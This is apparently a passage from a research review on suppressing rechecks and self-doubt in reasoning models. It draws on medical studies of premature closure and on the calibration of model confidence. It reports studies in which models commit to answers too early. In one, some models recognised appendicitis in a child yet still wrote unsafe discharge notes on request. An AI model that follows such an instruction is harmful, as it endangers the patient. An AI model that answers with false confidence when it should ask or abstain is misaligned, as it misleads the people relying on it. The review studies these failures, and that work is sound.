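| Model | Accuracy with no blocking | Accuracy with selective blocking | Accuracy with all rechecks blocked | Tokens saved, selective | Tokens saved, all |
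|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 83.5% | 81.2% | 8.9% | 12.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a saving of up to 20.3% for the selective method, but in the detailed results that figure comes from blocking all rechecks, for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The selective method's largest saving was 16.8%, with the same model and problems, and accuracy rose from 95.8% to 97.2%, a gain of seven problems out of 500 in a single run. On individual problem sets, accuracy changes ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.2. Both extremes came from AIME sets of only 30 problems, so the averages are a better guide.

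### What the few corrective checks are worth

Blocking all rechecks is a fairly direct test of whether removing checks changes little because most of them change nothing. If that were true, accuracy should have held, but it fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Compared with selective blocking, complete blocking saved only another three or four per cent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points.

It matters a great deal which checks a developer blocks. Suppose a model makes 1,000 checks, of which 100 are corrective, a share in the middle of the range that Long and colleagues report. Blocking half of the checks at random would remove about 50 corrective ones. Blocking the same number with a selector that wrongly blocks 5% of the corrective checks would remove only 5.

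| Rule | Checks blocked | Useless checks among them | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at random | 500 | 450 (90%) | 50 of 100 |
| Selector | 500 | 495 (99%) | 5 of 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 of 100 |

Both developers save about the same amount of computation, but the first loses ten times as many corrections. The first could still truthfully say that 90% of the blocked checks were useless. That percentage mostly reflects how common useless checks are, and it would be the same if the developer blocked every check. The share of *corrective* checks that the method blocks is more informative, but Long and colleagues don't report it.

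A small share of corrective checks can also affect a larger share of questions, because one trace may contain many checks. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced its first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, raising the number of wrong answers from 13 to 28 out of 500. Some of this loss probably came from cutting off rethinks. Kang and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model should continue to a third candidate. The average loss shrank only from 3.8 to 2.9 points, and the token saving fell to 24.5%.

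The same pattern appears in *REIN* (2026), a method that combines reflection with the option of declining to answer. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong draft answers and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong. These changes affected only about 3% of the drafts, but corrections outnumbered new errors by almost four to one.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same concentration outside mathematics. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 small models on six benchmarks, which included logic, visual puzzles and general knowledge. Traces in which the model corrected itself were more accurate than the others, by 12 points for text models and 20 points for models that also take images. Among traces in which GPT-4o detected a reasoning failure, the difference was 39 points. These associations don't show how many wrong answers the corrections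 prevented. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. On a set of visual mathematics problems, the accuracy difference fell from 30 points in a 2-billion-parameter model to 5.9 in a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Later steps and passed checks

A defender of suppression can fairly reply that losing a correction doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because a later step may catch the error. In the dosing trace, the model added up the doses by day after correcting its total, and that sum would have exposed the error if the earlier check hadn't. Suppose 100 errors would each normally be covered by two checks, either of which would catch the error. If a developer blocks half of all checks at random, about 25 errors lose both checks and survive, compared with about 50 if each error had only one check.

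The later check can rescue an error only if it isn't blocked too. If the developer blocks every check, all 100 errors survive. A selector based on similarity could also block both checks, because two checks of the same calculation are likely to match the same stored episodes. The losses that Long and colleagues measured when they tried to block every recheck already reflect any rescue by later steps. They also reflect some rechecks that weren't blocked, because the detector switches off for three steps after each block.

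*Thought Branches* (2025) offers a way to measure this redundancy. It has a model regenerate its reasoning from the point where a sentence appeared, and counts the rounds until the idea in that sentence stops coming back. For corrective checks, this count would show which corrections the model tends to make anyway and which depend on one particular check.

However, a check can be useful even when it confirms the original answer. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a check catches eight of the wrong ones and passes all the right ones. Only two of the 92 answers that pass are wrong, so the chance of error for those answers has fallen from 10% to about 2%, although the check changed none of them. That matters if somebody uses the model's confidence to decide which answers need human review. A check that only repeats the original method provides much weaker evidence, because it can repeat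 the same mistake.

Some experimental evidence fits this reply. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models' calibration improved as the chain of thought went on. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of a reasoning model's slow thinking. But slow thinking involves more than confirmatory checks, so these results don't show how much the checks contributed.

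Confirmatory checks can also be useful in training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two non-reasoning models on traces cut off at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longer traces were about four points more accurate, almost entirely because their first answers were better. Removing apparently useless checks from training data could therefore make a model less accurate, even if removing them from a finished model's output would do little harm.

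### Labels from a model judge, and data from mathematics

GPT-5's close agreement with a human expert suggests that it applied the labels consistently. But the labels, like counts of "wait", miss checks that aren't announced with a phrase such as "let me check". Nobody knows whether these unannounced checks are corrective more or less often than the announced ones.

The share of corrective checks also depends on how researchers collect them. In the pool of stored episodes that Long and colleagues used for their method, about 30% of rechecks were corrective, at least twice the 5–15% in their main analysis. They don't explain the difference. The pool may differ because it labels whole episodes of checking, while the main analysis labels single steps. If 30% is closer to the truth, suppression puts considerably more corrections at risk.

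A judge also can't pick out decorative checks from the text. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, altering a written verification step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. If many checks have so little effect, the case for suppression is stronger, but a developer would have to intervene on the checks to find out how many do.

The reliance on mathematics is a larger gap. Software agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, seem to check their work too rarely. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, studied seven recent coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The agents ran a recognisable check after only 6.2–13.6% of their rounds of editing, before editing again or finishing. Adding a separate model to review the work raised average accuracy by 3.9 to 9.5 points,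 depending on the benchmark and the form of review. In one task, an agent tested its own search pattern and declared the job done. The reviewer then tried a log entry with the date before the IP address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed the pattern.

Self-checks helped less consistently. When agents had to recheck their own work before finishing, the average change ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 6.2 points, and some versions cost over 1.7 times as much as running the agent normally. The gains show that a developer can't assume from mathematics results that an agent already checks its work too much. But these checks involved running code, and the best results came from a second model, so the experiment doesn't show that suppressing doubt in a coding agent's chain of thought would cause errors.

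## Premature closure in doctors and in models

Doctors also sometimes stop checking too soon, and medical researchers have studied the consequences for decades. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines premature closure as the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Every doctor has to stop considering alternatives at some point, and closure is premature when the evidence doesn't yet justify stopping.

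Because the definition concerns alternatives, the closest equivalent in a chain of thought is a missing rethink, the kind of step that corrected the number of doses in the dosing trace. The medical research is therefore most relevant to methods that suppress changes of approach, such as NoWait, SEAL and any rule that ends the reasoning early. It is less relevant to the selective method of Long and colleagues, which is meant to keep rethinks.

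### Anchoring, confirmation bias and search satisficing

Medical writers distinguish premature closure from several related errors. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) illustrates anchoring with a doctor who mistakes a patient's aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) for a heart attack. The table extends this example to the other errors and adds an equivalent from the dosing problem.

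| Error | What goes wrong | Patient with chest pain | Dosing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An early impression carries too much weight | The doctor thinks of a heart attack at once, and later findings barely change that view | The model divides 48 by 6 and treats eight doses as settled |
| Confirmation bias | The search favours evidence that fits the first idea | The doctor looks for signs of a heart attack and discounts a difference in blood pressure between the arms | The model rechecks 8 × 250 but not the number of doses |
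| Search satisficing | The search ends once something turns up | The doctor finds a real heart attack and doesn't look for the tear that caused it | The model corrects one slip and doesn't look for another |
| Premature closure | The reasoning ends while a reasonable alternative remains | The doctor settles on a heart attack and doesn't order a scan of the artery | The model answers 2,000 mg |

These errors overlap. In the pilot study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring tended to occur with premature closure. *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* treats search satisficing as a subtype of premature closure. Norman (2026) notes in *The stories the data can tell* that attempts to show that reviewers agree on which bias is present have failed. Any count of premature closures in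 doctors or models therefore depends partly on who labels them.

### One hundred diagnostic errors

Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine. They found the cases through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then read the records and interviewed the doctors where possible. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, and system factors such as poor communication and inefficient processes contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon. But most errors had several causes. The researchers counted 548 contributing factors in 93 cases and judged that nobody was at fault in the other seven.

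These figures don't show how often premature closure causes harm, because every case in the study was an error. Suppose doctors make 10,000 diagnoses. In 9,000 cases they stop at the first plausible answer, and 90 are wrong. In the other 1,000 they keep looking, and 10 are wrong. The error rate is 1% either way, but a study of the 100 errors would find an early stop in 90 of them, so early stopping would look like the main cause even though it made no difference. The study's sources, which included autopsies, also favour serious errors, so 33 deaths in 100 cases isn't a death rate for diagnostic errors in general.

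Hindsight is also a problem, because reviewers who know the right diagnosis can easily conclude that it deserved more attention at the time. Hindsight had the opposite effect on Peng and colleagues' overthinking labels, making checks look unnecessary.

### A provisional diagnosis that became certain

Newman-Toker (2013) analyses a single case in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, written for PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in two parts of his brain, and a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis of the brain and gave him steroids and cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system. He improved and went home.

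He felt well over the next month, but repeated MRI scans showed the masses getting worse. The doctors slowly reduced his steroids because his symptoms had improved, and another scan showed further progression. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. He had surgery and chemotherapy but declined rapidly.

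Newman-Toker considers the original diagnosis reasonable because vasculitis explained all the symptoms. Starting treatment also made sense, since vasculitis can cause strokes. After treatment began, the doctors stopped questioning the diagnosis. They took the patient's improvement as confirmation, but steroids also relieve symptoms caused by swelling around a brain tumour. The doctors gradually came to regard the provisional diagnosis as certain and recorded it that way, although the new evidence weighed against it.

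A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the improvement should have counted. Suppose the probability of vasculitis is 80% before treatment and that of a tumour is 20%. Suppose also that steroids relieve symptoms in 80% of patients with vasculitis and 70% of patients with a tumour. Once the patient improves, the probability of vasculitis is

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 82%.

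Now suppose the masses keep growing in 20% of treated vasculitis patients and 90% of tumour patients. After the follow-up scans, the probability of vasculitis is

(0.64 × 0.2) ÷ (0.64 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.9) = 50%.

With these numbers, the improvement barely changes the odds, but the scans bring the probability that the diagnosis is correct to about 50%. A doctor who had done this calculation would have ordered another biopsy much sooner.

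Newman-Toker doubts that general training about biases, or standard warning signs such as a failure to respond to treatment, would have changed the outcome, and prefers measures taken before the doctor settles on a diagnosis. One is a "diagnostic time out", a deliberate pause in which the doctor asks why the problem can't be something else, and another is to attach a percentage of certainty to every diagnosis. The team that treated the man never fully learned how uncertain the pathologist was, and a note reading "vasculitis, 80%" would have been harder to pass on as a fact. An earlier diagnosis probably wouldn't have saved him, since over 95% of patients with glioblastoma die within three years, but he could have decided differently how to spend the time he had.

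Uncertainty can disappear from a chain of thought in much the same way. An intermediate answer written without a "probably" can become a fixed premise for the reasoning that follows. The sentence that Long and colleagues insert to block a recheck makes this more likely.

### An experiment with an early distraction

Case reviews can't establish what made a doctor stop. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible cause in a randomised experiment. Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Some versions of each case contained a salient distracting finding, a striking detail that suggests a wrong diagnosis. For example, a man with cirrhosis of the liver had had prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which might suggest that the cancer had returned.

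Each student diagnosed four cases without a distracting finding, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the researchers recorded how long the student spent on each. A fully correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

| Distracting finding | Average accuracy | Errors matching the distraction | Reading time per word |
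|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

An early distraction cut accuracy by more than half and reading time by 11%. Al Essa and colleagues interpret the shorter time as a direct sign of premature closure, which earlier studies had only inferred. They acknowledge that confirmation bias could also explain the shorter time if students read the rest of the case mainly to support their first idea.

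Less reading can't explain all of the harm. Distractions at the end produced nearly as many matching errors as early ones, even though reading time was not significantly shorter than in the undistracted cases. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between early and late distractions.

Norman's more basic objection is that the distracting finding is evidence, so even a perfectly rational reader would move towards the wrong diagnosis after seeing it. Some of the errors may therefore not be due to bias. But a rational reader who considered the whole case would reach the same conclusion wherever the finding appeared, so the objection doesn't explain why only the early distraction shortened reading time.

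The participants were preclinical students with an average age of 20, and they did poorly even without a distraction. Al Essa and colleagues warn that experienced doctors might respond differently, although earlier studies found similar effects on accuracy in residents (qualified doctors in specialist training). The researchers also accept that their instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and said that first impressions are often correct. The instruction to hurry is the part of the experiment most like suppressing self-doubt, but every student received it, so the results don't show what difference it made.

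Al Essa and colleagues see premature closure as a consequence of a doctor's confidence in an early, mistaken idea, rather than as a separate bias. They also argue that doctors who know enough to tell similar diseases apart can resist such distractions. This fits poorly with Graber and colleagues' finding that inadequate knowledge was uncommon. If closure follows from early confidence, a method that blocks doubt whenever a model seems sure could remove the checks most needed to catch a confident mistake.

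### Models that answer when they should hold back

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the term to language models that give an answer or clinical guidance when it would be safer to ask for more information, decline, or send the patient for urgent care. They tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Companies have since released stronger models.

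Their simplest test used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and told the models they could abstain. On the altered questions, the models still picked one of the remaining options about 70% of the time on average.

The researchers also tested conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by doctors, and 191 adversarial requests that doctors designed to draw out unsafe answers. They ran every test again with a safety prompt. For the multiple-choice questions, they told the models to abstain unless highly confident. For the conversations, they told them to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to express uncertainty instead of speculating.

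| Test | Premature closure, original prompt | Premature closure, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed (250 questions) | 55–81% | 29–65% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed (245 questions) | 53–82% | 34–66% |
| HealthBench (861 questions) | 21–45% | 16–38% |
| Adversarial requests (191) | 59–91% | 51–82% |

The safety prompt helped every model on every test, but each model still failed on more than half of the adversarial requests. Grok 3 improved most on MedQA, where its failure rate fell from 75% to 29%, but it also answered fewer of the unaltered questions correctly. The other four models' accuracy on those questions fell by an average of only one percentage point.

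On HealthBench, the models responded to signs of danger much better than to missing information. They answered prematurely 73–96% of the time when a question lacked necessary context but seemed low-risk, compared with 5–36% when it suggested an emergency. A model that decides whether to think more based on how a question looks on the surface could therefore miss cases that seem harmless because someone left out the important detail.

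These tests measure something broader than premature closure in doctors. A model may consider every option on an altered exam question at length and still choose one, because exam questions normally have an answer. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to discharge the child with antibiotics. Some models identified appendicitis as the likely diagnosis but still followed the unsafe instruction and wrote the notes.

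*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes the failure of having high confidence in a wrong diagnosis from that of answering when it would be better to ask or abstain. A model can have low confidence and answer anyway because its training favours responding. Extra checking might correct the wrong diagnosis, but it won't necessarily change the decision to answer. DeepSeek R1's chain of thought normally contains a good deal of doubt, yet the model chose an option on 78% of the altered MedQA questions.

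The open-ended test scores also depend on language models as judges. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, was the judge for the main results, though a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

### Models that have to ask for evidence

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in a position more like a doctor's. Each model worked through 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds: a first visit, a hospital work-up, and a final stage with detailed laboratory and genetic results. In each round, the model could request one item of information at a time before it committed to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%.

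The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which contained genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), although better models may also be better at asking. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, only 34.4% were fully correct by the last round. The task also became harder, and about half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round no longer counted as fully correct in the third, mostly because the models did not specify the exact subtype of the disease.

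Little of this was obvious from the models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,008 samples of reasoning from 17 models and judged that 91% met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. It flagged biases or process errors in only 8.8%. Search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common, but that ranking rests on 93 labels from one model. The labelling excluded incomplete work-ups and missed findings, which the researchers measured separately. Reasoning can look careful because each step follows from the last, even when the model never requested the result that would have changed its conclusion.

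In one trace, Qwen3 Next 80B had settled on a lymphoid disorder that can follow a transplant. The patient had a rare blood cancer called BPDCN, and tests that could tell the two apart were now available. The model wrote "Wait", but then discussed what it had submitted in the previous round. It looked at its answer's score, treated a "partially correct" diagnosis as correct, and kept it. Anyone measuring reflection by counting doubt words would have counted this "Wait" as an instance of it.

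Qwen3 Next 80B also wrote the longest reasoning of the 17 models, averaging 2,743 words per step. It came 31st out of 32 overall and fixed only one of its 14 faulty first-round diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 178 words per step, came first overall and fixed seven of its eight. This shows that length is a poor measure of care, but not that brevity helps, because the two models differ in many other ways. Most models wrote more in the final round than in the first, even though they requested less information.

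*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of more and less reasoning. It gave models the findings of 1,050 published cases one at a time. After each finding, a model had to wait for the next or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked when the evidence became sufficient.

When Feng and colleagues turned on the thinking mode in seven models, all seven committed earlier, answering before the evidence was sufficient in 94–99.7% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, the share of early answers rose from 35.3% to 99.6%, and accuracy among answered cases fell from 59.2% to 13.9%. In a separate test with nine models, the researchers blocked answers until the evidence was sufficient, and accuracy in the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points.

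This result counts against the assumption that more reasoning protects against premature closure. In this test, the models needed more evidence, but reasoning for longer about the evidence they already had made them less likely to wait for it. The result doesn't isolate the effect of self-doubt, because a thinking mode adds a whole chain of thought.

The order of the evidence can also affect when a model commits. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split cases into ten parts and varied where the laboratory results appeared. When the results came in the second part, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that point in 75% of cases. This fell to 13.9% when they came in the fifth part and 8.3% when they came in the last, probably in part because the model had often answered already. The pattern resembles the effect of an early distraction on the students,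 except that the laboratory results were genuine evidence. GPT-5-mini could also revise a diagnosis. On MedQA cases, later evidence changed its first answer from wrong to right 20% of the time and from right to wrong only 1.7% of the time.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested models for search satisficing by having them interview simulated patients with several conditions. In patients with two conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one suggested by the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other. Forcing it to continue for up to 20 questions mostly added wrong diagnoses, so stopping early was only part of the problem. The model also failed to use the additional questions well.

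### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

*Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* describes premature closure as stopping before the doctor has gathered or verified all the information. Failing to gather information and failing to verify it are separate problems, and suppressing self-doubt affects them differently.

A doctor can settle on a diagnosis before ordering a scan. A model answering an ordinary benchmark question already has all the evidence it will get, so it can only settle on an answer before re-examining that evidence. Self-doubt can lead it to notice a contradiction or try another approach, but can't supply missing information. A model that works as an agent is closer to the doctor's position, because it can also request new information.

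| Situation | What an early stop can miss | Could suppressing self-doubt cause this? |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves a mathematics problem | An error in its working or approach | Yes, directly |
| A model reads a complete patient record | A conflict between facts in the record | Yes, directly |
| A model reads an incomplete record | The need to ask for more or abstain | Possibly, if doubt helps it notice the gap |
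| An agent can request tests | New evidence, as well as conflicts in the evidence it has | Possibly, if doubt leads it to request a test |

The brain-tumour case involved both kinds of failure. The second biopsy was new evidence that somebody had to order, while the follow-up scans were already available and conflicted with the diagnosis. The medical comparison is a good one for the error with the scans, because a model with a complete record could also settle on vasculitis early and never return to the question.

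The causes of premature closure are less comparable. A doctor settles on a diagnosis too soon in a particular case, perhaps because of time pressure or a misleading first impression. A developer who suppresses a model's self-doubt changes how it handles every case, including those it would otherwise have reconsidered. Experience with individual doctors therefore provides little evidence about the effects of such a standing restriction.

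Checking also has different downsides for doctors and models. Newman-Toker points out that further medical tests can expose a patient to radiation or produce a false alarm that leads to a brain biopsy. A model's recheck takes time and computation and can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it doesn't injure the patient directly. Rechecking may therefore be worthwhile for a model even when further testing would be excessive for a doctor.

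Al Essa and colleagues took less reading time as a sign of premature closure. This measure also does not carry over to models, because suppression is meant to reduce processing. A model that uses fewer tokens may have skipped a necessary rethink, or it may only have skipped repeating the same calculation. To show premature closure, researchers have to find a mistake that the model would have caught without suppression.

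None of these model studies measured the effect of suppressing self-doubt. Handler and colleagues changed the prompt, Braitsch and colleagues compared different models, and Feng and colleagues switched the entire thinking mode on or off. Fang and colleagues varied the timing of questions and evidence, while Kesmen and colleagues varied the patients' conditions, the opening symptoms and the length of the interview. The studies show that models can commit to an answer too soon even when nobody has suppressed their self-doubt. Suppression could make this worse, or it could make little difference if the doubt it removes rarely leads a model to consider an alternative or seek more evidence.

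## Overconfidence and the use of confidence to decide when to stop

The third premise in the case for suppression is that developers can tell in advance which checks are useless. Many methods use the model's confidence to do this. Certainty-guided blocking removes words of doubt when the model seems confident in its answer, and early stopping ends the reasoning when an answer repeats. Either method can work only if confident answers are usually right, including on questions where a mistake would matter most.

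### Calibration on average and on one kind of case

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. As *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* points out, such a model still gets 30% of those answers wrong, but it does so at the rate it predicts. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

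P(correct | confidence = t) = t, for every value of t.

The usual measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. An error of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

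A model can have an error of zero and still have a serious problem. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions about drug doses, 50 of them for patients with kidney failure.

| Stated confidence | All answers right | Routine questions right | Kidney questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 570 of 600 (95%) | 552 of 560 (98.6%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| 75% | 225 of 300 (75%) | 218 of 290 (75%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
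| 55% | 55 of 100 (55%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | None asked |

The calibration error is 41 percentage points on the kidney questions but zero over all 1,000 answers, because the model's slight underconfidence on hundreds of routine questions cancels out its gross overconfidence on a few dangerous ones. A rule that skips checks at 95% confidence would skip them on 40 kidney questions, 22 of which the model gets wrong.

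A stopping rule also needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which answers to check. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance).

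*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* extends the idea of miscalibration to four kinds of failure:

- "Probabilistic" miscalibration is a failure to match a requested distribution. For example, a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 may choose 7 over 60% of the time.
- "Semantic" miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence in a claim and whether the claim is correct.
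- "Distributional" miscalibration is a range of outputs that is too narrow, such as stories that keep repeating the same stereotypes.
- "Metacognitive" miscalibration is a misjudgement of the model's own competence, such as spending nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3.

Overthinking is therefore also a form of miscalibration. A developer who suppresses checks when the model is confident is trying to fix a metacognitive failure, and the fix depends on good semantic calibration.

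### Why doctors' confidence is a poor warning

Doctors also use confidence to decide when to stop looking. *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge* (Cassam, 2017) draws on an experiment in which 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case had four stages, from the patient's history to definitive test results. After each stage, the doctors gave up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

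The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors requested fewer additional tests. The doctors did notice some of the difficulty, since they asked for more reference materials on harder cases.

The experiment used only four cases, and a doctor who rates their confidence at 7 out of 10 doesn't necessarily expect to be right 70% of the time. A doctor who is well calibrated across ordinary patients will also look overconfident on a set of unusually hard ones, much like the model on the kidney questions. This is a reasonable defence of the doctors, but a patient with a hard case still gets almost no warning from the doctor's confidence.

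Berner and Graber (2008), in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, argue that doctors generally underestimate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. They also stress that doctors make most diagnoses quickly and automatically, and that most of these are correct. Stopping early usually works, which may be part of why the errors it causes are hard to notice.

The wider evidence is more mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviewed 77 studies, of which only 33 analysed calibration. It found little evidence that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy, and some studies reported underconfidence, especially among trainees. The link between confidence and testing was also inconsistent. The review did not assess the quality of the studies.

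Studies suggest that doctors' confidence depends more on how much information they have gathered, while their accuracy depends more on how good it is. In one study, doctors became more confident when they received extra information that had no diagnostic value. In another, asking doctors to explicitly consider alternatives improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas studies that merely told them to reflect found no such benefit. In a chain of thought, the closest equivalent to considering alternatives is a rethink that tests a real alternative, and the closest equivalent to merely being told to reflect is a "wait" after which the model reconsiders nothing.

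Cassam argues that overconfidence is "stealthy", meaning that it makes itself harder to detect. People need some humility to reflect critically on their own thinking and discover its faults, and overconfident people tend to lack it. A careless person, by contrast, can still be open-minded enough to notice their carelessness.

Even people who learn they are overconfident may be unable to correct their overconfidence. Cassam cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of assessors who predicted how well Israeli army candidates would do in officer training. Feedback showed that their predictions were little better than guesses, but they still felt sure about each new candidate. Cassam therefore prefers "forcing functions", such as a car door that can't be locked while the key is in the ignition, which work whether or not a person sees the need for them.

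A stopping rule based on confidence can hide errors in a similar way, whatever the model's character. If the rule skips checks whenever the model is confident, its confident errors go unchecked, and the record of caught errors contains only those the model was unsure about. An operator who studied that record for the dosing model would find none of the 22 confident kidney errors and might conclude that the 95% threshold was safe. The equivalent of a forcing function is a check that runs regardless of confidence, either on a random sample of answers or on every question of a risky type.

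### Doubt as a source of good calibration

Suppressing self-doubt may also remove some of what makes a model's confidence reliable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compares six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

To find out why, the researchers took finished traces from a distilled 32-billion-parameter model and removed one component at a time, using GPT-4.1 for the finer edits. They gave each edited trace back to the model and asked for an answer and a confidence level. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

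| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without explicit reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking almost quadrupled the calibration error while accuracy stayed about the same. On a second set of factual questions, the error rose from 0.195 to 0.341. Reasoning can therefore affect the model's confidence in an answer even when it doesn't change the answer.

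Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident. It nearly always reported either 95% or 65% confidence, but its answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong. An operator could correct the overconfidence by measuring how often answers at each level are right and reporting that rate instead. Removing alternatives and backtracking also made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which this correction can't fix.

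This experiment doesn't directly test suppression. The editor kept only the parts of the trace that supported the final answer, so accuracy was unlikely to fall, and the model was reading a one-sided case for that answer. A model that can't write "wait" while reasoning might reach a different answer or express its doubts in other words.

More reasoning doesn't guarantee better calibration either. In the same study, adding "Wait" to the end of a trace to force more thinking did not reliably help. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models could judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. Reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgements right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%.

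*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that deeper reasoning made models more confident in answers that stayed wrong. Calibration error rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. This is similar to doctors becoming more confident as they collect information that doesn't help.

But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the reverse on problems with several correct solutions. As the problems became harder, models with short chains of thought missed more of the solutions but stayed highly confident, while models with long chains appropriately became less confident.

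These studies varied the total amount of reasoning, so they can't isolate the effect of self-doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues separated self-doubt from the amount of reasoning more directly in their labelled traces. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the strongest signs that a trace would end in a right answer. Expressions of uncertainty often didn't predict whether the answer would be right, or were associated with wrong answers, so a model can learn to express doubt without learning when it is warranted.

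### One internal direction for confidence and backtracking

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined how confidence affects a model's decision to stop. The study tested three open 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

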